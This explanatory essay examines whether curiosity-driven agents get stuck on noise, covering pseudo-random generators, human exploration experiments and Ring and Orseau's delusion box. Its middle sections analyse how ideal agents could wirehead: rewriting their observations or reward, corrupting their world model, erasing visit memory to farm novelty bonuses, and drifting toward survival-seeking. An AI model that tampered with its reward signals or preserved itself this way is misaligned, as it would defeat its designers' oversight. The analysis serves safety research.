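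Suppose one of these generators chooses the television's channels. After about 77 presses, the agent has seen 256 bits of output, which is in principle roughly enough to identify the seed. An ideal agent could then work out the seed and predict every later channel, but a realistic agent can't, so it keeps receiving 3.32 bits of surprisal per press.

An agent rewarded for learning progress would leave the channels once its predictions stopped improving. That is reasonable given its abilities, even though the channels are predictable in principle. It would miss a discovery because of its limits, but it would not get stuck, whereas an agent rewarded for surprise would stay.

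Weaker generators lie between these extremes. The simplest common type, a linear congruential generator, multiplies its last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third number, m:

xₜ₊₁ = (a · xₜ + c) mod m

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers could learn to predict sequences from linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the previous one, x, as (ax + c) mod m. The transformers could do this for values of m up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, even when the constants a and c had not appeared in training.

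Tao and Barkeshli then tested transformers on permuted generators, which scramble each number before releasing it. A transformer needed about ½√m outputs before it could predict the next one with at least 90% accuracy, or 128 outputs when m is 2¹⁶ and 1,024 when m is 2²². At the smaller size, larger networks needed only half as many outputs as smaller ones to reach the same accuracy, so less of the sequence was effectively noise to them.

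But the number of outputs required grows quickly with the size of the generator's state. NumPy, a widely used programming library, defaults to a permuted generator with a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held at that size, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs.

Knowing how the generator works can matter much more than the size of the network. Tao and Barkeshli describe a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the internal state of a 128-bit generator of this kind from 64 outputs, in at most about 20,000 processor hours. The attacker must already know the generator's multiplier, modulus and scrambling rule.

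Training also had long plateaus. With m at 2²⁰, a network trained from scratch was only 4% accurate after 75,000 training steps, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, and its error had barely fallen for most of that time. A network that started with weights learned on a smaller generator skipped the plateau and became much more accurate.

As with the unknown script, an agent that follows learning progress would probably leave during such a plateau. If it had practised on an easier generator first, its predictions might improve soon enough for it to stay. Whether a source counts as noise can therefore depend on the agent's size and the order in which it encounters things.

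*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can simulate linear congruential generators and the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. But a transformer trained on a generator's output may still fail to find the weights that simulate it. Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers can make progress on cryptographically secure generators.

### When the real world is not on the list

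The guarantees for the Kullback–Leibler agent also assume that the true environment is on its list. Aslanides calls this the only strong assumption in the setup. If the assumption is false, the agent can mistake noise for information.

If the agent's list contains only deterministic environments, it cannot represent a button that picks channels at random, and must treat the channels as a fixed schedule that it hasn't yet seen. If it starts by considering every schedule equally likely, each press rules out nine-tenths of those that remain. By its own calculation, the agent gains 3.32 bits of information from every press, however many times it has pressed before, so it behaves like a Shannon agent even though its objective has not changed.

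An agent's list of hypotheses can allow for randomness and still leave out the correct probabilities. For example, an agent might consider only two possibilities for a fair coin, that it lands heads 90% of the time or that it lands tails 90% of the time. A run of heads convinces the agent of the first theory, and a run of tails brings it back to the second. Whenever it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, the next toss moves its belief in one theory from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.53 bits.

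If either theory were true, the agent would soon settle on it and expect almost nothing from further tosses. With a fair coin, the counts of heads and tails keep returning to equality forever, though more and more rarely, and each time the agent again expects 0.53 bits from the next toss. Because the Kullback–Leibler agent's utility is the fall in entropy, each return to equality cancels its earlier gain, and its total never exceeds one bit. An agent rewarded instead for the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones gains from every shift in either direction, so its total has no upper limit. Adding a fair coin to the list of theories would solve the problem, but the agent has no reason to do so if it treats the list as complete.

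A neural network has a similar problem. Its list is, in effect, the set of worlds its weights can represent, and that set may not include the real one. A larger network can represent more worlds, which should help, but it still may not represent randomness correctly. In the earlier example, adding more deterministic schedules would not help.

### The cost of an exact answer

One way to avoid leaving out the true environment is to include every environment that a program can simulate. But no program can then calculate the agent's predictions exactly, because it would have to know which of infinitely many programs go on to produce a given observation.

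Leike and Hutter showed that, for such an agent with any finite planning horizon, a policy within a chosen margin of the best is "limit computable". A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but there is no way to tell when it has settled. For an exactly optimal policy, their method requires a machine that can consult an oracle for whether programs ever halt, and even this machine reaches the answer only in the limit. They expect that this result cannot be improved.

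Computation time becomes a problem long before the list is infinite. In AIXIjs, the planning time of the Kullback–Leibler agent grows with the square of the number of environments on the list. The narrow list for a 10 × 10 maze has 100 environments, which is manageable. But as Aslanides and colleagues note, a list of every 6 × 6 maze with two kinds of tile would have about 70 billion. They kept the broad list manageable by having the agent model each tile separately.

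Real agents must therefore approximate information gain, using measures such as recent learning progress or disagreement among several models. If the approximation overestimates the information in some source of noise, a better planner is more likely to find that source and stay there. Improving the planner without improving the estimate could make an information-seeking agent behave more like a surprise-seeker.

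### A wall of random bits

Suppose the agent's list of possible environments includes the true one, its estimates are exact, and it has all the computing power it needs. It comes to a wall printed with a million random bits that never change.

A wall of fixed random bits differs from television static because it can be learned. The agent gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities before reading a bit, so reading it yields one bit of information about the environment. Reading it again yields none. An ideal information-seeker with enough time will therefore read the whole wall, even though no part of it helps to predict any other part.

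The agent may also read the wall first. Suppose it could instead spend 30 steps on an experiment that would yield 20 bits of information about how its world works. The experiment averages two-thirds of a bit per step, while reading the wall yields one bit per step. If the agent prefers to get information sooner, it will start the experiment only after it has read all million bits. Greater capability doesn't change this order, because the agent has already correctly calculated how much information each option provides. That calculation doesn't measure whether the information is worth having.

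If the wall displayed the binary digits of π instead, the ideal agent would soon lose interest. These digits also look random, but a short program can print them. With Solomonoff's prior, the total surprisal of the digits cannot be much more than the length of that program, so the agent would learn to predict the rest of the wall. For a million truly random bits, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits that prints them.

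The wall's value also depends on how the agent divides the possibilities into hypotheses. One hypothesis may be an environment where chance decides each bit when someone first reads it, and the bit then stays fixed. No observation could distinguish this environment from one where the wall was printed in advance. However, its description doesn't specify the bits, so under this hypothesis reading them reveals nothing about which environment the agent is in. If the agent gives the two explanations equal weight, each new bit is worth half a bit of information instead of one. The reward is halved, but the agent still has a reason to read the entire wall.

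By Finzi and colleagues' measure of structure, epiplexity, the wall contains almost none, despite its million bits of entropy. This is because the best short program for predicting random bits treats each one as a fair coin toss. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about files full of random keys and hashes, which contain a lot of information but almost nothing a model can learn. A reward for epiplexity would give an agent little reason to read the wall.

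Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and it would need some care to adapt it into a reward. One of their rough estimates adds up the gap between a model's error and its final error over the course of training. This sum resembles the total reward in Bhaskara and Wang's method. If the model trains on new random bits each time, its error doesn't fall and the estimate is close to zero. But an agent can keep returning to a wall of fixed random bits and memorise it, so its error would fall and it would seem to have learned something. To avoid rewarding memorisation, the designer would have to measure improvement on parts of the wall that the agent has not yet read.

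## Would a curious agent manufacture its own surprises?

In most of the experiments above, the noise was already in the environment. An agent with more control over its surroundings could build its own source of noise, or change its sensors to produce whatever readings earn the most reward.

### A box that rewrites observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analysed this possibility using an imagined device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Every action has two parts, an ordinary action and a short program for the box.

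1. The ordinary action goes to the inner environment, which is the world outside the box.
2. The inner environment returns an observation, oᵉ.
3. The box runs the agent's program d on that observation, and the agent receives only the output, o = d(oᵉ).

The program initially passes every observation through unchanged. If the agent sends a program that ignores its input and prints a blank screen, the agent will see a blank screen whatever is happening outside.

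The agents are again ideal, and they don't know in advance that their actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that an agent has explored enough to assign a high probability, P(DB), to the box's existence. They then ask which of four agents would use the box.

### Three agents that use the box

A reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can therefore program the box to replace that number with 1. Let r be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Per step, Ring and Orseau compare two bounds:

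value of using the box > P(DB) · 1

value of not using it < P(DB) · r + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

The second bound is generous to the honest policy, because it assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The first bound exceeds the second when P(DB) · (2 − r) > 1, which gives the threshold:

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r)

For r = 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is about 67% sure that the box exists. For r = 0.9, the threshold is about 91%, so an agent that is doing well must be surer before it switches. These figures are upper limits, and the agent may switch at a lower probability. If r = 0.5 and the agent also expects an average of only 0.5 in worlds without a box, any probability above 50% is enough.

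The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, but the delusion box (DB) can produce the observations that count as success in three. The box saves seven steps, so the agent uses it once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to print something easy to predict, such as the same picture at every step. Ring and Orseau argue that it will discover this option early, since a predictor makes roughly −log₂(w) errors while learning something to which it initially gave probability w. If worlds with a box have a combined probability of 1/16, the agent makes about four errors in learning that there is a box. It would make about 1,000 in learning exactly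 which world it is in, if that world started at 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a human drug user, but say the agent can still see the world because it needs to overwrite only its reward. The other two agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world.

### Why the knowledge-seeker looks elsewhere

The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its utility is minus the total probability of the worlds that its observations have not ruled out, and it counts this utility at a fixed distance in the future.

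Suppose the agent starts with 1,000 equally likely worlds, of which 400 contain a box, and sends a program that prints a red screen. The agent would see red in all 400 worlds with a box. Seeing red can rule out worlds without a box, so the first red screen may teach the agent something, but no number of red screens can distinguish between the 400. Using the box can therefore raise the agent's utility to at most −0.4, whereas observing the inner environment could eventually leave one world and a utility of −0.001.

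This is why Ring and Orseau say only that the agent will not use the box "consistently". Orseau gave the intuition in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said that rewards are easy to fake, but an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it "already knows what it would introduce".

Orseau also warned against confusing knowledge with good prediction. An agent whose only goal was to predict all its possible futures might enter a trap where every action led to the same observation, because its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent gives such a move no value.

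Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" and offer proofs only where they can. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments about the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument for the knowledge-seeker covers only a variant that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning agent to behave similarly.

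Standard information theory supports this conclusion, because a known, deterministic program cannot add entropy to its input. If the box reports only whether a die shows an odd or even number, the entropy of each throw falls from 2.58 bits to 1, and if it just relabels the six faces, the entropy stays at 2.58 bits. Once an agent knows that the box exists, no such program can raise the agent's expected surprisal above what it could get by looking directly.

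The same fact doesn't protect an agent rewarded for squared prediction error. Suppose a pixel outside the box is randomly black or white, coded as 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A program that copies this pixel across a 64-pixel screen raises the total squared error to 16, even though the screen still carries only one bit. Such an agent could use a deterministic box to amplify any small noise it finds.

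### A random source inside the box

All the environments in Ring and Orseau's analysis are deterministic programs, and their knowledge-seeker chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its observations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes explicit that such an agent may prefer the outside world to the delusion box if it cannot predict that world and the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability.

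If the box can do that, the argument fails. On a screen of 64 black or white pixels, uniformly random pictures carry 64 bits each, the most any source can provide. An agent that maximises entropy would have no reason to look at anything else. The 2011 agent would even seem to be learning. If its list contains a separate deterministic world for each sequence the source might produce, every picture rules out nearly all the remaining worlds. The total probability of the worlds left then falls far below the 0.4 at which it stopped before.

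In the interview with MIRI, Orseau conceded that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and can become addicted to noise, which Orseau said one could well consider "self-delusion". Orseau was describing a detuned television, but a box with a random source is a similar case.

Ring and Orseau also describe a surprise-seeking agent, which earns a reward of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction, and argue that it cannot use the box to maximise its utility either. A random source would reverse this result too. The agent's prediction would be wrong 90% of the time if the source chose among ten equally likely pictures, and practically every time if it produced 64 random pixels.

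A random source in the box would also affect what the agent does to stay in operation. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a box then behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival, because it earns the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. They argue that a surprise-seeker is different, since staying intact does not guarantee surprises. But with a random source in the box, staying intact almost guarantees them. Their reasoning therefore implies that the surprise-seeker would come to resemble a survival agent, although they do not draw this conclusion.

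Changing the objective from entropy to information removes the attraction to a random source in the box. If the information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues recognises the source as random, it expects to learn nothing from it. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the two objectives coincide when every environment the agent considers possible is deterministic, so Ring and Orseau's setting could not show which objective kept the knowledge-seeker out of the box.

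An information-seeker's total reward is also finite if its initial uncertainty has finite entropy, because there is then only a finite amount to learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use this fact in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* to show that an agent that explores in proportion to its expected information gain will explore less and less. For 1,000 equally likely worlds, the limit is just under 10 bits, and using a box cannot raise it. A surprise-seeker gets more than six times as much from one random 64-pixel screen.

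### Programs whose output the agent cannot predict

The box could also run a deterministic program whose output is too hard to predict, such as a secure pseudo-random generator with a seed the agent chose. An ideal agent can work out the output in advance, so the program doesn't surprise it. A real agent may know the program and still not know what it will print. It could run a second copy to find out, but a neural network trained to predict the next screen usually can't do that.

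Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a weak class of models or a limited view of the world can cause "exactly the same problem" as true randomness. Orseau's claim that the agent already knows what it would introduce can therefore be relied on only if the agent has enough computing power to follow its own programs.

No paper cited here tests such a box. A surprise-seeking agent would probably stay and one rewarded for learning progress would leave, as with the television whose channels came from a secure generator.

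An agent can run a program whose output it can't predict without deceiving itself. It could, for example, use the box as a calculator to test whether a large number is prime. The answer would be new to the agent and worth knowing, but it would reveal nothing about which environment the agent is in, so under the strict definition of a knowledge-seeker, the calculation is worth as little as a red screen.

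Some designers want agents to create their own unknowns. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes PowerPlay, a framework by Schmidhuber in which an agent must invent its own problems. The agent pursues compression progress, which means finding shorter descriptions of its past experience. It gets no reward for a problem it can never get better at, even one it invented, whereas an agent rewarded for surprisal can get reward just by watching a generator.

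### Tampering with the predictor

A curiosity reward depends on the agent's observations, its world model and often its memory, so an agent could in principle tamper with any of them. Most theoretical work on tampering concerns agents that simply receive a reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds on Ring and Orseau's delusion box and represents tampering as a function that turns the true reward into the one the agent sees. If the agent rewires its sensor to report 1, the function returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

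Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish corrupting the reward from corrupting the observations, and give the delusion box as a hypothetical example of the second. In one remedy they discuss, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. It then has nothing to gain from changing that function, because it judges the change by the current one. It could still corrupt its observations, since the unaltered function would then score false observations. Everitt and Hutter consider this problem harder because observations come earlier in the causal chain and the agent cannot directly see the state of the world behind them. A 2019 paper by the same researchers has replaced the 2018 report.

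Their distinction has a consequence for curiosity that they do not discuss. When an agent is rewarded for prediction error, its world model is part of its reward function, so a worse model earns the agent more reward. If the agent could damage the model, for instance with data that made it forget, familiar rooms would become surprising again. Scoring plans with the current world model would remove this incentive. It would also stop plans from accounting for boredom, because the tenth visit to a room would score as highly as the first.

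Rewarding learning progress offers some protection even without this remedy. Suppose a model's error on a skill rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as the model forgets, then returns to 0.2 as it relearns. Signed progress gives rewards of −0.3 and then +0.3, which cancel out, and discounting makes the cycle a slight loss because the penalty comes first. The absolute version that Chartouny and colleagues favour gives +0.3 both times, so an agent could gain 0.6 each time it forgot and relearned the skill.

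### Forgetting on purpose

An agent could exploit a novelty reward by erasing its record of past visits. With a bonus of 1/√N for the Nth recorded visit to a room, 100 visits to the same room yield about 18.6 in total. If the agent erased the record after each visit, the total would be 100.

These programs already forget some of what they store. The episodic memory of Savinov and colleagues' agent has a fixed capacity, and once it is full, each new entry replaces a random old one. In a long enough attempt, a place the agent explored early on could count as new again. The agent would only have to keep moving until the old entries for that place were replaced, without altering its memory itself.

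Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study a related problem in which the environment edits the agent's memory. An agent can sometimes detect an edit because its memory contains actions it would never have taken. But they prove that an environment can keep deleting parts of the memory without leaving any such sign. They also argue that if a knowledge-seeking agent has a trustworthy clock, the environment can secretly alter its memory only a finite number of times, because the environment would have to predict the agent's actions and cannot keep doing so. They note that some systematic rewriting might still go undetected.

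This protects a knowledge-seeking agent against an outside forger who has to make up plausible memories. But an agent that shortened its own record would not need to forge anything, and afterwards it might be unable to tell that it had already collected the reward.

### What trained agents have done

Trained agents face a milder version of the problem. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that is the source of randomness in its environment can reward itself without making any progress. The television in their maze, with its remote control, works like a delusion box that has a random source and covers only part of the agent's view.

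Choosing actions at random does not by itself raise an ordinary prediction-error reward, because the world model receives the chosen action as an input and only has to predict what follows from it. If an agent randomly chooses to turn left, for example, the model does not have to predict the left turn, only its result.

An agent could get curiosity reward from its own random choices if its world model doesn't retain them. In a hypothetical example, the agent sets a ten-position dial at random, closes a panel over it and waits until the dial no longer appears in the few recent frames that the model receives. Opening the panel then gives the agent 3.32 bits of surprisal about its own earlier choice. If the model kept a record of the agent's actions, it could predict the setting and the surprisal would be zero. Many curiosity agents do predict from only a few recent frames.

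A robot could also create surprises through its own movements. Pathak and colleagues note that noise in a robot's motors makes its limbs move unpredictably. If fast movements are noisier than slow ones, a reward for prediction error could teach the robot to flail.

There are few documented cases of trained agents making their own surprises. The clearest is the inverse-dynamics agent that Savinov and colleagues saw persistently firing at the walls of a maze, "thus creating interesting pictures for itself". The agent changed what was in front of it by ordinary means, and its sensors registered the shots correctly, so it was not deceiving itself in Ring and Orseau's sense.

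None of the experiments discussed here shows an agent making its actions random, erasing its memory or spoiling its world model to collect a curiosity reward. This is weak evidence that agents would not do so. In the usual set-up, an agent can move, shoot or press a button, but it can change its world model and visit counts only through the experience it collects.

There is also little evidence on other kinds of agent. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task, and notes that despite much theoretical discussion, "empirical demonstrations remain limited". A direct test of curious agents would give an agent a control that erases its record of past visits, and compare how often the agent used it with and without a novelty bonus.

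## Are people drawn to noise too?

Recent experiments cast doubt on researchers' long-held assumption that people are not drawn to the noisy TV. People spend time on random events that teach them nothing, sometimes with no money to gain, but they usually keep learning about the rest of their surroundings.

### What makes people curious

Psychologists have mostly asked what triggers curiosity, while philosophers have also asked what it aims at. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares seven psychological theories of why curiosity tends to peak when people know something about a subject but not everything. Daniel Berlyne traced curiosity to conflict between rival responses, so someone who can't decide whether Venus or Mercury is the hottest planet is more curious than someone who is sure or has no idea. In George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, curiosity depends on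 how uncertain people are about a question and how much attention they pay to it. Other theories hold that people prefer tasks of intermediate difficulty, or that they follow learning progress, as Schmidhuber's agents do. In a 2020 "rational analysis", Dubey and Griffiths start instead from curiosity's purpose and ask what a person should learn next to make their knowledge as useful as possible.

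Dubey and Griffiths write the value of a person's knowledge as a sum:

V = p₁·c₁ + p₂·c₂ + p₃·c₃ + …

Here pᵢ is the probability of meeting thing i in the future, and cᵢ is the person's confidence in dealing with it. A person should be curious about whatever would raise V fastest. Suppose confidence rises quickly at first and then levels off. If everything is equally likely to come up again and equally easy to learn, the least familiar thing is the best choice. If people are more likely to meet again what they have already met often, the gain is proportional to

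−(1 − c) · log(1 − c)

which peaks at a confidence of about 63%. The same aim therefore favours novelty in one kind of world and half-known subjects in another.

Noise is a problem for any theory in which people simply prefer tasks they are moderately good at. As *The Curious U* points out, someone with this preference would get stuck predicting a screen that turns black or white at random, because they would be right half the time however long they watched. In Dubey and Griffiths's formula, a confidence of 50% gives 94% of the maximum curiosity. Their derivation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that exposure raises confidence, but someone who used intermediate confidence as a shortcut for deciding what to explore would stay at the screen. Following learning progress avoids this problem in principle, although people have to estimate their progress from a few unreliable results.

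### Four guessing games, one of them random

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues tested whether people follow learning progress. They analysed data from 382 people who played four online guessing games, each with its own family of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player saw a monster, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately found out whether the guess was right. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose the family themselves.

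In three of the families, a rule linked a monster's looks to its food. In the fourth, the program chose the food at random every time. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play whatever they liked. The table shows how each group divided its time.

| What decided the food | Told to learn | Free to choose |
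|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature, with a second that is irrelevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Nothing (random) | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Players told to maximise their learning chose the one game with nothing to learn in 36.92% of their 250 turns. Players who were free to choose picked it in 23.43% of turns, close to the 25% expected from random choice.

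Ten and colleagues then fitted a model to each player's choices. It scores a game by combining the player's recent success with the recent change in that success:

score = w₁ · (share of correct guesses) + w₂ · (learning progress)

The program computed both from the last 15 turns of that game, and measured progress by comparing the earlier part of those turns with the later part. A model with both terms fitted better than one with either term alone, and was the best model for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the others. Hou and colleagues cite the study in their paper on Learning Progress Monitoring.

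A player can care about progress and still choose noise, because the choice also depends on how often the player succeeds. Among players told to learn, w₁ was negative on average, so they tended to choose games they often got wrong. An example with invented results shows the effect for a player with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. An easy game with 95% success and no progress scores −0.95. A hard game with 65% success and 10 points of progress scores −0.55. The random game, with 50% success and no progress, scores −0.50, so the player chooses it. If progress on the hard game rises to 20 points, its score becomes −0.45 and the player chooses that game instead.

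Luck can also look like progress. If a player guesses 15 coin tosses, the success rates for the first seven and the last eight typically differ by about 26 percentage points. So the model's measure would often have shown progress in the random game.

Not everyone sought progress, even though including it in the model improved the fit. The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero in both groups (0.06 and 0.08), with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so many players must have had a negative weight. These players tended to avoid games in which they were improving, and a model that includes progress would fit their choices better too.

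Ten and colleagues compared players whose choices depended mainly on progress with players who mainly sought difficulty. The progress-driven players spent less time on the random game, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of the others. This fits the theory, but the researchers sorted the players by the same choices they then compared. A player classed as seeking difficulty will tend to pick the random game, because it has the lowest success rate.

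### Why this doesn't show that people avoid noise

Neither group spent clearly less than an equal share of its time on the random game. If people simply avoided noise, at least those who were free to choose should have spent less time on it.

The result for the other group doesn't prove an attraction to noise either. Asking people to learn about all four families suggests that each has something to learn, and failing at one is a good reason to practise it more. In principle, players already had enough evidence to stop. If each of the two varying features had two values, the random family contained four kinds of monster, and the chance that 15 random outcomes would fit any fixed rule linking looks to food was at most 1 in 2,048. But few people remember every earlier result, and a player might suspect a rule that depends on something else, such as the order of the monsters.

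Some of the time players spent on noise may not have slowed their learning much, because once someone has mastered the other three games, only the random one is left to work on. The players told to learn spent more time on noise than those who were free to choose, and they also learned more, with 88 of 196 mastering all three games compared with 52 of 186.

### When people leave a noisy game

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, studied when people leave one activity and what they choose next. Fifty-five participants played with three cartoon characters that hid behind a long hedge, and clicked where they expected each to reappear. One character's position varied widely around an average that rarely changed. Another stayed close to its average, but the average often jumped. The third fell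 in between on both. Participants got no reward for good guesses and could switch characters whenever they liked.

Players were more likely to stay with a character while their errors were shrinking. An increase of one standard deviation in learning progress lowered the odds of switching by about 12%. Novelty had no clear effect on when players switched, but it strongly influenced which character they chose next. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by about 2.4, compared with about 1.3 for the same increase in expected progress. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

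Players' errors fell over time for the other two characters but not for the noisiest one, which they also liked least. This is better evidence that people dislike noise than the monster games provide. But players who call a character their least favourite would not necessarily leave it, and this character was not pure noise, since players could learn its average position.

Not every study finds that people follow progress. Poli and colleagues discuss a 2014 experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, in which people chose among 64 games. Their next choice was unrelated to how much progress they reported making. They moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games to familiar ones. Poli and colleagues suspect that people are poor at reporting their own progress, so in their own study they calculated it from a model of the guesses.

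People also differ in how they use learning progress. Poli, Koolen and colleagues (2024), in *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 70 people a longer version of the game. Those whose parents reported more autistic traits in them persisted longer with each animal, relied on learning progress later in their exploration, and performed better. One of the four hiding patterns was too noisy to learn. However, the analysis left out everything players did in later rounds once they had reported being bored. That makes sense for a study of curiosity, but boredom should drive people away from noise, so the results are less informative about how people respond to it.

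### Fifty random pictures

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), 12 people searched for a goal through a chain of pictures, where a wrong click often led back to the start. They needed 118 clicks on average to reach the goal, whereas clicking at random would have taken about 10,000. A model of novelty-seeking explained their search better than a model of surprise-seeking. But people had seen the pictures near the goal least, so following novelty was a good way to find it. The experiment therefore couldn't show what people do when novelty doesn't lead to the goal.

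Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, added a place where it does. They recruited 63 people and analysed 57. The environment had 61 states, each represented by a picture, and three buttons moved the player between them:

- Six pictures formed a path to a goal.
- Two were traps that the player had to leave through the start of the path.
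- Three were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.
- The remaining 50 formed a random region without any reward.

A button on the fourth picture of the path led into the random region. There, two of the buttons always jumped to another random picture and the third always led back to the path, so the region worked much like a television with 50 channels and an off switch.

Players had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals with different values, but not that the path would almost certainly lead to the same goal every time. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The researchers randomly assigned the reachable goal's value for each player. Players who found the 2-franc goal could still hope for a better one, while those who found the 4-franc goal could not.

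Before reaching any goal, players learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more time in the random region. Over the next four rounds, the 2-franc group spent the most time there, and their searches did not get shorter. Some players in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the region, although they knew the way to the best prize.

For the 2-franc group, exploring was reasonable at first. Five visits to the known goal would pay 10 francs in total, while finding the 4-franc goal in the second round and returning to it each time would pay 18. The region also takes a while to rule out, because after 100 random jumps a player would still have missed about 7 of the 50 pictures, and players didn't know how many there were. Each fruitless search should have made the next one less attractive, but this group's searches did not get shorter.

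The players had learned the map, so poor memory doesn't explain this. At the end, the researchers gave them the pictures of the path and the traps, one picture from the random region and one they had never seen, and asked them to draw the connections. All three groups did far better than chance, and 30 of the 57 players drew the whole route from the traps to the last picture before the goal. About 28% linked the fourth picture on the path to the one from the random region, and half of those players had never made that jump. Nobody linked the fourth picture to the unfamiliar one. Many players had evidently understood that the button could lead anywhere in the region.

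Modirshanechi and colleagues may have underestimated how strongly noise attracts people. They excluded four players who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks, treating this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. They may have been careless, but anyone who got badly stuck in the random region would also have taken far more clicks than average.

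### Why novelty fits better than information

The researchers compared four models of the players' choices. Three assumed that players sought novelty, surprisal or information gain, respectively. The fourth assumed that players had no curiosity reward but started out optimistic about finding money. The novelty model fitted the largest share of players, followed by the information gain model. In the last round, the novelty model predicted over 60% of clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

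Their novelty reward differs from the count-based bonus used in many artificial agents. It depends on how rare a picture is relative to the others:

novelty = −log(share of all views that were of this picture)

Suppose a player spends half the time on the 50 random pictures and half on the eight pictures of the path and traps, spread evenly within each set. Each random picture gets 1% of the views and has a novelty of 6.6 bits, while each of the other eight gets 6.25% and has a novelty of 4 bits. These values stay the same however long the player continues. A bonus of 1/√N would also favour the random pictures, but after 10,000 total views it would fall to 0.1 for them and 0.04 for the others, so a few francs would easily outweigh it.

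This helps explain why the novelty model can fit a steady search, whereas information gain fades as the player learns how the region works. It also means the result supports a particular kind of novelty-seeking, in which rare things stay attractive.

Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that the full model is a summary of behaviour and may not match how people actually decide. It has 27 adjustable numbers, including separate weights on money and curiosity for each group. They also distinguish their task from passively watching static, since the players chose to press the button and each press brought up a distinct picture. They compare it to scrolling through social media, where people keep looking for new videos even when they have more rewarding things to do.

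### When chasing novelty pays

A habit that wastes time in one experiment may help people in other settings. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with different curiosity rewards in many kinds of maze. Some mazes had a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, and some had a room where actions led to random places. The researchers judged the agents on how quickly they found every state, how accurately they learned the layout, and how evenly they spread their visits.

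Agents seeking information gain were generally best at finding states and learning the layout, while agents seeking novelty were best at spreading their visits evenly. Spreading visits evenly matters when the environment can change. In one test, a reward appeared without warning after 2,000 steps, and the novelty-seekers found it fastest. By then, the information-seekers had little left to learn and moved almost at random. The information-seekers did best when the agents knew where the late reward was, or when it had been there from the start.

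Agents that weighted novelty and information gain equally came close to the best result on every measure in all 135 types of maze. Agents that sought only novelty did poorly at finding new states in mazes with many branches, because they sometimes returned to a rarely visited place instead of trying an action they had never taken.

People who keep revisiting rare places may be prepared for a world in which new opportunities appear without notice. No such opportunities appeared in the experiment with the 50 random pictures, but the players had no way to know that. Novelty is also easier to track than information gain, because it needs only a record of how often one has seen each thing, while information gain requires beliefs about what every action will do. Seeking novelty could therefore be a good shortcut for people with limited memory, but the simulations can't confirm this because the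 agents had perfect memories and planned efficiently.

Novelty-seeking is useful if the rare places might come to contain something valuable, but it doesn't help someone who has good reason to think they never will, such as a player who has already found the best prize.

### Putting people and agents on the same task

To compare people fairly with artificial agents, researchers need to give both the same task and measure separately how much time each spends on noise and what each learns. Both measures are needed because time alone can be misleading. In the monster games, the players told to learn spent more time on noise than the others, yet more of them mastered all the learnable games.

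The experiment with the random pictures comes closest to meeting these conditions. Modirshanechi and colleagues ran 500 artificial agents of each kind in the same environment, with curiosity as their only reward, and report the results in their supplementary materials. Information-seekers found the goal after a median of 57 actions, novelty-seekers after 68, and surprise-seekers after 74. Agents that acted at random needed 236.

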